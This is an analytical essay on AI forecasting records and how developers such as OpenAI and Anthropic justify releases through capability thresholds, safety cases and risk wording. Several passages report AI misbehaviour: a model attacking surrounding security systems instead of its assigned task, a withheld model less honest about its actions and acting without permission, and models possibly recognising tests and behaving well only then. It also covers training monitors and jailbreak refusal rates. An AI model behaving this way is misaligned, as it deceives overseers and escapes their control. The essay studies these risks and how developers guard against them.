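The institute now regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement among them and half from each expert's own uncertainty, neither of which a median shows.

In a survey in late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader commented that the hard set had only 15 problems, so the model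 had solved five, about three more than the median forecast for 2026. This result would be weak evidence on its own, but it fits the pattern from 2022.

A survey in April and May 2026 asked for forecasts of a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of software task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a system completes 80% of the time. The highest estimate for any system was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) points out that more than seven months of the year were left. The result didn't yet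 refute the experts' forecast, but nearly all the progress they expected by December had already happened.

Forecasters who answered the same question in 2025 and 2026 expected AI to have a larger effect on society the second time, and superforecasters changed their forecasts more than experts did. Superforecasters now expect AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than experts expect, although they were the more sceptical group in 2022.

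Mathematics may have produced the clearest surprise. In late 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a few famous problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. In November, Zvi's weekly newsletter, *AI #196*, reported that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, which is one of these problems. If the proof stands, good forecasters gave a low probability to something that happened within months.

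Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, considers two explanations for these failures. One is that forecasters made a single correlated mistake about the years 2022 to 2026, and we should expect them to do better in future. The other is that their usual method doesn't suit AI. Good forecasters start from how often something has happened and adjust slightly, but people who reasoned from one big idea, such as that larger models keep getting better, have done better on AI. We don't yet have enough evidence to tell which explanation is right. If the second is, a forecaster's good record on elections is a poor reason for a developer to trust her on AI.

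### Did everyone underestimate AI?

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. When company heads said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to eighteen months. Todd says he underestimated progress too, although critics had accused him in 2025 of believing company hype.

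Not every result fits this pattern. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined survey forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public attention to AI. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that by March its author had found her January forecast of task length too cautious. She also thought she had been wrong to predict that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, but found that result more ambiguous on closer inspection.

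Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that some well-known forecasts predicted much faster progress on real work than has occurred. Using data from OpenAI and Google, he says AI systems handle much shorter tasks there than benchmarks suggest. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that systems completed inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than extrapolating METR's chart would predict. This is compatible with Todd's results, because people can underestimate how well AI will score on tests and still overestimate what those scores mean for ordinary office work.

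Some forecasts also change quickly. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they now expected AI capable of replacing a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed down. Their most bullish member had previously put the chance of this before 2029 at 50%. They changed their minds mainly because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Forecasters should respond to evidence, but a board shouldn't build a plan around an exact date if one rough estimate can move it by a year or more.

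Even careful surveys can go wrong over wording. According to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the institute's panelists estimated what share of the panel would choose "rapid" to describe AI progress in 2030, but the survey report presented their answers as the probability of rapid progress. A panelist who expected 20% of the panel to choose "rapid" might have been certain that progress would be slow.

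### When AI systems make the forecasts

A developer could now ask an AI system for the forecast. In October 2025, superforecasters were still ahead of the best model on ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. That model was GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.101, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

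Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected that the comparison used human forecasts from 2024, made by superforecasters who mostly worked alone and rarely updated their numbers. The institute acknowledges that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment also doubts that the systems forecast independently, because GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) compared later entrants with the market prices they had been given. By 11 August 2026, 442 of them had scored worse than the market price, and none had reliably beaten it.

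Live contests against current human forecasters avoid the problem of the old baseline. They also ask about events whose outcomes aren't yet known. Many earlier claims of parity relied on asking AI systems about events that had already happened, and *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that information about the answers can leak into such tests.

In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, for the first time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a separate contest in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 points a year earlier. The latest gap is far too small to show that either side is better, but four professionals still finished above every individual AI system. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks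 language models are now close to the best human forecasters on social and political questions, though he works with a company that builds such systems. A year earlier he had written that they could not compete.

A release decision most needs a conditional forecast, which compares how likely a catastrophe is if the developer releases the model with how likely it is if the developer doesn't. These contests don't cover such forecasts. Alexander reports that the institute tested them about a year before his post and found that AI systems did significantly worse on them. Even a good conditional forecast may mislead. Suppose companies tend to release widely when their safeguards are strong. A forecaster could then correctly say that full releases rarely lead to catastrophe, even though fully releasing this particular model would make one more likely.

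The institute is studying the difference with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see how the game turns out. They can't do this in the real world, and it is too early to say how well the results will carry over to it. Like everyone else, AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress, so using them in place of human experts doesn't remove that error.

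### Narayanan and Kapoor against extinction probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI, because a government that restricts people's freedom must be able to justify the restriction to them. They know of only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and think none works for extinction from AI. They do not object to forecasting in general.

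Insurers estimate probabilities from groups of similar past cases, as Knight described, and for car accidents the choice of group doesn't matter much. To estimate the probability of extinction from AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

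Astronomers also have a theory of how the frequency of asteroid impacts falls as their energy rises. It lets them extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to one large enough to wipe out humanity, which nobody has observed. AI researchers have no comparable theory. Some have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but those estimates depend on much less well-supported assumptions and don't address loss of control.

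Only the forecaster's own judgment remains. People can reasonably trust an unexplained judgment if the forecaster has a good record on similar questions, but here there are no similar questions. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that ordinary scoring hardly detects overestimates of the probability of rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they forecast, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always states the true probability. The other does too, except that she says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Only one forecast in a hundred differs, and then by less than a percentage point. We would need about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would get the better Brier score.

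That calculation depends on mixing a few rare events with many common ones. If researchers asked only about rare events, they would notice the exaggeration quickly. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 500 unrelated events whose real chance is one in a million. She expects about five to happen, but almost certainly none will, and if her forecasts were right, the chance of seeing none would be less than 1%. So researchers can find out who exaggerates rare dangers in general. They still can't test forecasts of extinction this way, and someone who judges bank failures well may know nothing about AI.

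Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the published numbers are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about catastrophe are more likely to take up forecasting. They also say scoring rules lead an uncertain forecaster to report the average of the probabilities she thinks possible, which may be well above her median. But the average is the right number to use in a decision based on expected utility. In the release example, a developer that thinks p is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% should act on 5.05%, which is high enough to rule out full release.

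Evidence published since 2024 supports their main claim better than some of their others. As they would have predicted, it shows no link between short-run accuracy and views on risk. But they advised anyone who used the estimates to prefer the forecasting specialists to the AI experts, and the experts were less wrong about AI progress. Both groups underestimated that progress, which weakens the suspicion that forecasters exaggerate everything about AI. It doesn't show that they underestimate the danger, since AI can be powerful without being uncontrollable.

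### What defenders of these numbers reply

Alexander has argued that there is nothing wrong in principle with giving a probability to a unique event. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree. They say their objection is empirical and applies only to using these numbers in policy, so his argument doesn't answer theirs.

Other defenders point out that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", which one reader may take to mean one in a hundred and another one in a billion. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that numbers cause confusion too. They mention that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%.

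An extinction probability can commit the person who gives it to claims about nearer events. Suppose someone puts the risk at one in a million, but says she would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. Under the rules of probability, she can then give such an attack at most a one in a thousand chance. An attack like that might happen soon, so people can ask whether she really believes it is that unlikely. This gives others a way to criticise her extinction estimate, though it adds no support for it.

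Defenders also value changes in a forecast. Metaculus forecasters raised their estimate of the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, and the invasion began on 24 February. A government watching those numbers would have had a warning while commentators still disagreed. This worked because troop movements and failed talks kept giving forecasters new evidence. The two sides disagree about whether forecasters have any comparable evidence about human extinction.

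A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that the uncertainty also applies to their own claims. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably make extinction more likely, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they know that. They promised to argue for this claim separately, but they give no reason to accept it in the essay.

### Can anyone predict new knowledge?

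David Deutsch adapts a more general objection from Popper. The future depends partly on what people will discover, and nobody can know the content of a discovery before someone makes it, because knowing it would already be making it. So nobody can predict events that depend on future discoveries, and Deutsch calls attempts to do so prophecy. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he observes that people in 1900 had not thought of nuclear power or the internet at all, rather than considering them unlikely.

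The argument is convincing about the content of discoveries, but forecasters often need to know much less than that. In 2022 nobody could have described the system that would reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad three years later. But someone could have seen how fast earlier systems had improved and given that result a good chance. Extrapolating the trend did at least as well as individual participants in the tournament. Deutsch could answer that a trend is not an explanation and may stop at any time. That is true, and it is a good reason to trust a trend less the further ahead one looks.

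His objection is stronger against forecasts of extinction by 2100, because they depend on which safeguards people will invent over several decades and on what AI systems themselves will discover. But it applies equally to anyone who is confident that nothing will go wrong.

In 2024 Masrani and his podcast co-host Ben Chugg, both Popperians, debated Liron Shapira, the host of *Doom Debates*, who defended the Bayesian view. They discussed whether it makes sense to put a number on every belief, and whether prediction markets and superforecasters show that it does. By Chugg and Masrani's account, they got only about halfway through the first subject, Popperian versus Bayesian reasoning. Masrani cited data that he took to show that forecasts more than a year ahead are not calibrated.

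If he is right about the data, probabilities for distant events deserve little trust, but probabilities for next month may still be reliable. A Bayesian can accept the finding and move her distant forecasts closer to long-run frequencies, where these exist. There is also little evidence about forecasts more than a year ahead. Alexander knows of one encouraging study of 25-year forecasts, and it covers only human forecasters. The two sides agree more on this than their philosophies suggest, since Masrani already accepts expected values when the outcomes are clear and the decision recurs often, and those are the kinds of questions on which forecasters can build a track record.

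### Which numbers deserve trust

Forecasters have a good record on clearly worded questions that are resolved within about a year and resemble many earlier ones. A developer can use such forecasts to estimate a competitor's release date or whether a law will pass, and should prefer the median of several people's forecasts to any one person's.

Forecasts of AI milestones deserve less trust. They do contain information, and Narayanan and Kapoor defend them because forecasters can build up a track record on them. But users should expect the median expert to predict benchmark results later than they happen, and should compare the forecasts with a simple extrapolation of the trend. They should also read the question closely. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a Metaculus question on whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040. More than 1,300 forecasters gave this a combined probability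 of 96%, but the question counted good marks in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science as a match. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought it meant little for policy.

There is more reason to trust a forecast of whether a new model's safeguards will fail within six months of release than a forecast of extinction, because the answer will come soon and developers have seen outsiders break the safeguards of earlier models. But there is less reason to trust it than the forecasts in the cases above, because it is conditional and depends on determined opponents, and nobody has shown that forecasters are good at such questions. In the release example, a combined forecast of 30% would still be useful, because full release would become the best option only if that forecast were seven times too high. A forecast of 3% would be much less useful. The developer should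 choose full release at 3% and staged release at 6%, but even a hundred similar releases would produce only about three failures at the lower rate and six at the higher, too small a difference to tell the rates apart reliably.

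## What do AI developers rely on when they decide to release a system?

AI developers rarely publish a probability that a release will end in disaster. They test what a model can do, compare the results with thresholds they set earlier, and add safeguards when the model crosses one. Then they judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They usually describe that risk in words such as "low" or "sufficiently minimized", whereas a Bayesian would want a number.

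### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold describes something a model might be able to do, along with the precautions its developer will take once the model can do it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't release a model that reaches the "High" threshold in a field such as cybersecurity until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. If a model reaches "Critical", the company must also sufficiently minimize those risks during development, even if it never plans a release.

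Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon. It reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team that would otherwise need one of the few hundred leading specialists to develop a new weapon could use the model instead. Anthropic has in mind weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

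Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a similar list, with lower "alert thresholds" meant to warn staff before a model reaches a dangerous level. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes the company's rule that company bodies, such as the AGI Safety Council, must then review and approve a response plan. In the September 2025 version of the framework, the company also said it would review a safety case before releasing a model that had reached one of the dangerous levels.

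Capability thresholds are easier to apply than limits on risk because testers can observe whether a model completes a task, but not the probability of a catastrophe. Thresholds have spread quickly. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that 11 companies have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic published the first one in 2023, and that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them. But setting a threshold requires judging which capabilities would make serious harm likely enough to matter, and developers seldom explain that judgement in detail.

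### "We cannot rule out"

Under a rule-out standard, safeguards apply unless the developer can rule out a dangerous capability. Anthropic applied this standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections even though it had not established that the model needed them.

OpenAI did something similar before releasing GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that the model had Critical capability in cybersecurity. A model meets that threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before, based on a few days of test results and the opinions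 of experts. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent.

The rule suits the evidence that testers can collect. One success against a well-defended system shows that a model can break in, but no number of failures shows that it can't, because the testers may have given it poor instructions or too little time. Popper used the same reasoning when he said that a single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. A developer that waited for proof of a capability before tightening its controls could work for weeks with a dangerous model under weak ones.

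Taken literally, though, the standard would require every safeguard all the time, because nobody can rule out anything about a new model. Developers must mean that they cannot rule the capability out with enough confidence, and a Bayesian will ask how much confidence is enough. Suppose stricter controls reduce utility by 5 units, and releasing a dangerous model without them reduces it by 500. If the controls would prevent the whole loss, they are worth having whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1%. If the loss were only 50, the threshold would be 10%. A developer that applies the standard sensibly will therefore demand stronger evidence of safety when the potential loss is greater, whether or not it writes down a percentage.

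Critical rationalists can read the same decision differently. On their reading, OpenAI acted because Astra's test results gave people a specific reason to doubt that the model fell short of Critical, and nobody could answer that doubt yet. The capability had been just as logically possible for GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model that OpenAI rated only High, so logical possibility alone was not the reason. This reading probably describes how the staff reasoned, but it doesn't explain how strong a doubt has to be before the company takes the expensive step of stopping work.

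OpenAI also uses the rule on a much smaller scale. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), automated monitors watch models during training and report possible breaches of important security boundaries to staff. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity. The time limit makes the rule definite by setting how long staff may investigate before they must act.

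### Releasing a model at the Critical level

OpenAI had earlier said that it could not rule the capability out, but by 1 September it had announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra also did well on that test and discovered two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In tests with experts, it broke out of a well-defended web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

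At that point OpenAI could no longer argue that the model was safe because it lacked the ability to do harm. It had to argue that its safeguards would hold against two dangers: criminals using the model, and the model itself taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised. Its published evidence includes these results:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused forbidden cyber requests from people trying to get round its safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |
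| Attacked surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task, with production safeguards off | 56% | 0% |

OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but the table doesn't show how it reached that conclusion from these percentages. The model still complied with 8.5% of the forbidden requests. OpenAI has other safeguards, including classifiers (programs that scan for misuse) and stricter rules for suspicious accounts. If those missed one in ten of the requests that the model accepted, about 0.85% of forbidden requests would get through, and someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 57% chance of at least one success. If OpenAI closed the account after five attempts, the chance would be about 4%. So the risk depends heavily on how quickly OpenAI detects persistent attackers, which a refusal rate doesn't measure.

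OpenAI also changed the plan. The public would get a version with tight limits on cybersecurity work, while the advanced capabilities would go first to a small group of testers and then to members of Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's warning that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. The plan combines a staged release of one capability with a wide release of the rest. A developer that can separate a model's abilities has more options than the developer in the release example, who had to treat the model as a whole.

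OpenAI held back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest with users about what it had done than its predecessor, and more prone to going ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business. The company didn't need a probability of catastrophe to make it. There was a serious criticism of the plan that OpenAI couldn't answer in time, and it still had the previous model to sell. A critical rationalist would recognise this reasoning, but the decision was easier than most because holding back cost OpenAI relatively little.

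### How Anthropic rules a capability out

A developer reports its tests of a new model in a system card. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, Anthropic says it treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It therefore released Opus 5.5 with the same extra biological safeguards as two earlier models.

Anthropic argued against CB-2 by comparing Opus 5.5 with Claude Mythos 5.1. It had found several weaknesses in Mythos 5.1 that it considered disqualifying, and Opus 5.5 had not improved on them. This reasoning is sound in form, because a model that replaces a leading specialist has to help with every stage, from designing a weapon to checking, preparing and spreading it. A serious weakness at one stage refutes the claim that it can do the whole job. But a team of scientists might cover that weakness themselves, or find instructions that make the model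 perform better than it did for Anthropic's testers. Anthropic acknowledged in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 that it held the judgement about that model "with some uncertainty". Its judgement about Opus 5.5 is subject to the same uncertainty because it relied on the comparison.

Anthropic has a numerical threshold for AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling means making two normal years' progress in one. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to using 9 times as much computing power, a doubled year's is equivalent to using 81 times as much. Anthropic reported that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling due to AI. Outsiders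 can criticise this finding more easily than "falls short of CB-2", because they know what result would have crossed the threshold.

### What does "low" commit a developer to?

Anthropic also rates the risk that a model with bad goals of its own will cause a catastrophe. It rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible" for Claude Opus 4.6. The July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relied on a rating of "very low" for an earlier model. In September, Anthropic raised the rating to "low" for Mythos 5.1, and it kept that rating for Opus 5.5. It explained that it had become less certain after disclosing incidents in which its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

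When the wording changed from "very low" to "low", readers learned that Anthropic was more worried than before, but not by how much. Its best estimate may have risen from 0.1% to 1%, or it may have stayed at 0.1% while the highest figure Anthropic took seriously rose from 1% to 10%. For the developer in the release example, full release would still be the best option if the estimate rose from 0.1% to 1%, but a range that reached 10% would rule it out under the cautious maxmin rule.

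Two board members could also agree that the risk was low while one meant 2% and the other 8%, which would lead to different choices in the release example. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "very unlikely" as a probability of 10% or less. That term would cover both figures, but readers would at least know that it excluded anything above 10%.

But a number would not commit Anthropic to anything unless the company had said beforehand what it would do at each level of risk. Otherwise, a company could release a model whether it announced a 3% risk or a 6% risk. Anthropic has promised particular protections for any model that reaches the CB-1 threshold, but its table of thresholds lists no such commitment for a change from "very low" to "low". It released Mythos 5.1 to vetted users, and a more restricted version to everyone, on the day it announced the higher rating.

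*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a LessWrong post about an earlier model, argues that in places the company's reassurance goes further than its evidence. The tests may not measure what Anthropic thinks they measure, the model may recognise when it is being tested, and very similar models did some of the judging. The post doesn't claim that the model was unsafe. Its objections are to the evidence for "very low", and they would apply equally to "0.1%".

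### Safety cases and their defeaters

Engineers who build railways, aircraft and nuclear plants often have to write down why they think a system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines the result, a safety case, as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines "safe enough" as not posing unacceptable risk, and says developers should be able to explain why they believe a system meets this standard both before they develop it and before they deploy it.

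A safety case starts from one main claim, which its writers divide into narrower claims until each is small enough to support with evidence. Suppose the developer in the release example wants to defend its staged release. Its main claim is that no approved user will obtain working instructions for a certain poison. It supports this with two narrower claims, that the filter stops such requests and that staff will cut off anyone who keeps trying. Its evidence is three months of failed attacks on the filter and a drill in which staff caught 19 of 20 simulated offenders.

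An argument written this way looks convincing, which is dangerous because people who want to release a model will look for evidence that supports the release. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, who worked on software safety at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed a remedy they called eliminative argumentation. The people writing the argument list every reason they can think of why it might be wrong, and then try to eliminate each one. These reasons are called defeaters, and they can cast doubt on a claim, a piece of evidence, or the step from the evidence to the claim.

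| Defeater | What it attacks | Developer's answer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| An approved user could sell access to a stranger | The main claim | Each account works only on registered computers | Eliminated |
| Outsiders may use methods that the testers never tried | The step from the tests to the claim about the filter | Paid outsiders attacked the filter for a month and failed | Eliminated |
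| The testers attacked an older version of the model | The evidence for the filter | They repeated the attacks on the final version | Eliminated |
| Staff knew that the drill was coming | The evidence for the staff | None yet | Open |

The developer now knows that its next step is to run a drill without warning. Before it made the list, it had a success rate of 19 out of 20 and no obvious reason to repeat the exercise. The answers can have defeaters too. For example, a month may be too short, or an approved user may let a stranger use a registered computer. The writers continue until they reach doubts they consider too small to pursue.

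This is close to Popper's advice to criticise a proposal as hard as possible, but Goodenough and his colleagues call their method a form of induction and trace it to Francis Bacon. They think people become more justified in believing a claim as they eliminate reasons for doubting it. Miller could accept the table but not that conclusion. Goodenough and his colleagues record progress as a pair of numbers, which here is three of four defeaters eliminated. The pair isn't a probability, because if a critic thinks of a fifth defeater, the record becomes three of five even though the safeguards are as good as before.

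Counting defeaters also gives each one equal weight and ignores any doubt left about those eliminated. Suppose the developer has eliminated every defeater, but each answer still has a 1% chance of being wrong, and any wrong answer would let the safeguards fail. With four independent defeaters, the chance of failure is about 3.9%, just low enough for full release in the release example. With five, it is about 4.9%, which is too high. So a critic could accept every answer in a safety case and still have good reason to oppose the release, which a Bayesian would notice but someone who only checked for unanswered doubts would miss.

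### Safety cases for training and release

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI set out guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. It said developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally these would be safety cases, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

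*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, describes OpenAI's guidelines for training runs. A member of another team must look for weaknesses in the safety case, assess the risk independently and write a report, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later discovers a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must be ready to pause every run that depends on the case. It would also automatically pause a run if staff did not respond to an important alert in time.

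This is eliminative argumentation with people assigned to do it. The dissenter looks for defeaters, and one senior person who finds an objection serious can veto the work. But the reviewers all work for the company that wants the run to go ahead. Zvi would like the board and ordinary technical staff to have vetoes too. He also worries about relying on lists of risks. OpenAI asks teams to consider whether their account of the remaining risks is complete, but no team can check its list against dangers that nobody has thought of. He doubts that even following all of the guidelines would give OpenAI a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

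In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI said it had introduced a safety case process and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before it was released to the public. Its training guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or public release, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI relies on different protections at each stage. During training, when it knows least about how a model will behave, it depends mainly on isolating the model from the internet and monitoring it. Once people outside the company can use the model, OpenAI relies more on the model itself behaving well.

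Anthropic's nearest equivalent is its Risk Report. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the company's Sam Bowman says that outside reviewers of an early version disagreed with some details but agreed that it had shown the risk to be very low. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is structured as a safety case. It defends eight main claims about misalignment in high-stakes settings, including that models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment is very unlikely. It supports the latter with four narrower claims, each only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" given a particular kind of evidence.

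Four modest claims can support a stronger one if they rest on separate evidence. Suppose that experience with earlier models leaves a 20% chance of hidden misalignment, and that Anthropic's tests would miss a misaligned model one time in five and never raise a false alarm. After a model passes, the chance falls to about 4.8%. But if a misaligned model would always recognise the tests and behave well, passing them is no evidence of alignment and the chance stays at 20%. Anthropic includes this possibility among the report's limitations, under the heading that models may be aware of evaluations more often than it believes. To judge how much that limitation matters, a reader needs some idea of the probabilities that "unlikely" stands for.

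Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, have worked on both parts of the problem. In 2024 they and colleagues elsewhere published a template for arguing that a model is not capable of dangerous cyberattacks. Its user lists ways the model could cause harm, picks tasks the model would have to perform in each, and tests it on them. OpenAI could no longer make that argument once Astra had passed such tests. In 2025 institute researchers helped write an example of an argument that relies on safeguards instead. In the example, an imagined developer pays people to attack its safeguards, measures how much effort they need, and uses the result to estimate how many would-be criminals would give up. This gives a risk estimate that the developer can update while the system is in use.

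### When competitors have weaker safeguards

Until 2026 Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever other companies did. In the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect that February, it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that any developer whose model crosses a threshold make a "strong argument" that the model won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. But it says it "cannot commit to following" its industry recommendations "unilaterally". It argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

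In the release example, holding scored zero because nothing happened if the developer held back. Suppose instead that a competitor will then win the customers with a less careful model, doing society 50 units of harm. Staged release is now better than holding if 60 − 140p > −50, which raises the limit on the failure probability p from 42.9% to about 78.6%. The choice between full and staged release doesn't change, because the competitor affects only the value of holding. A developer that believes it has a reckless competitor can therefore justify a release that will probably go wrong, and the competitor can make the same argument about that developer.

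The argument may still be correct in a particular case, so outsiders need to be able to examine it. Anthropic says its Risk Reports will explain whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, and it aims to have independent experts review the reports. It amended the policy in April so that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, can request such a review and must approve the reviewers. GovAI's analysts think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave promises in place that it won't keep. They leave open whether the change will do more good than harm, since that depends on how Anthropic applies it and how other companies react. Neither company's framework settles who should have to prove what to whom.

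### The case for numerical limits

Other industries accept explicit limits on risk. European and American aviation regulators require that any catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems be "extremely improbable", which in practice means no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. They based this figure on the accident record. Serious accidents once happened about once in a million flight hours, and system faults caused about a tenth of them, or one in ten million hours. The regulators assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic faults and divided this rate equally among them, which gives one in a billion for each.

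Nobody can test a part for a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years, so engineers calculate the figure from the failure rates of components. If each of two independent units has a one in 100,000 chance of failing during an hour, the chance of both failing in the same hour is one in ten billion. The calculation works only if its assumptions are right. After the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, American investigators found that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond to a fault more effectively than the crews did. Nobody could have found that mistake from the arithmetic alone, but investigators had a definite assumption to check because the assessment was written down.

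American nuclear regulators use a benchmark of one damaged reactor core per 10,000 reactor-years. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five cores have been severely damaged: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl, and three at Fukushima after a single tsunami. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years. This doesn't refute the benchmark, because the reactors were of different designs and most were not American, but people can compare the estimates with a record. There is no such record for catastrophes caused by AI, and there are no component failure rates from which to estimate their probability.

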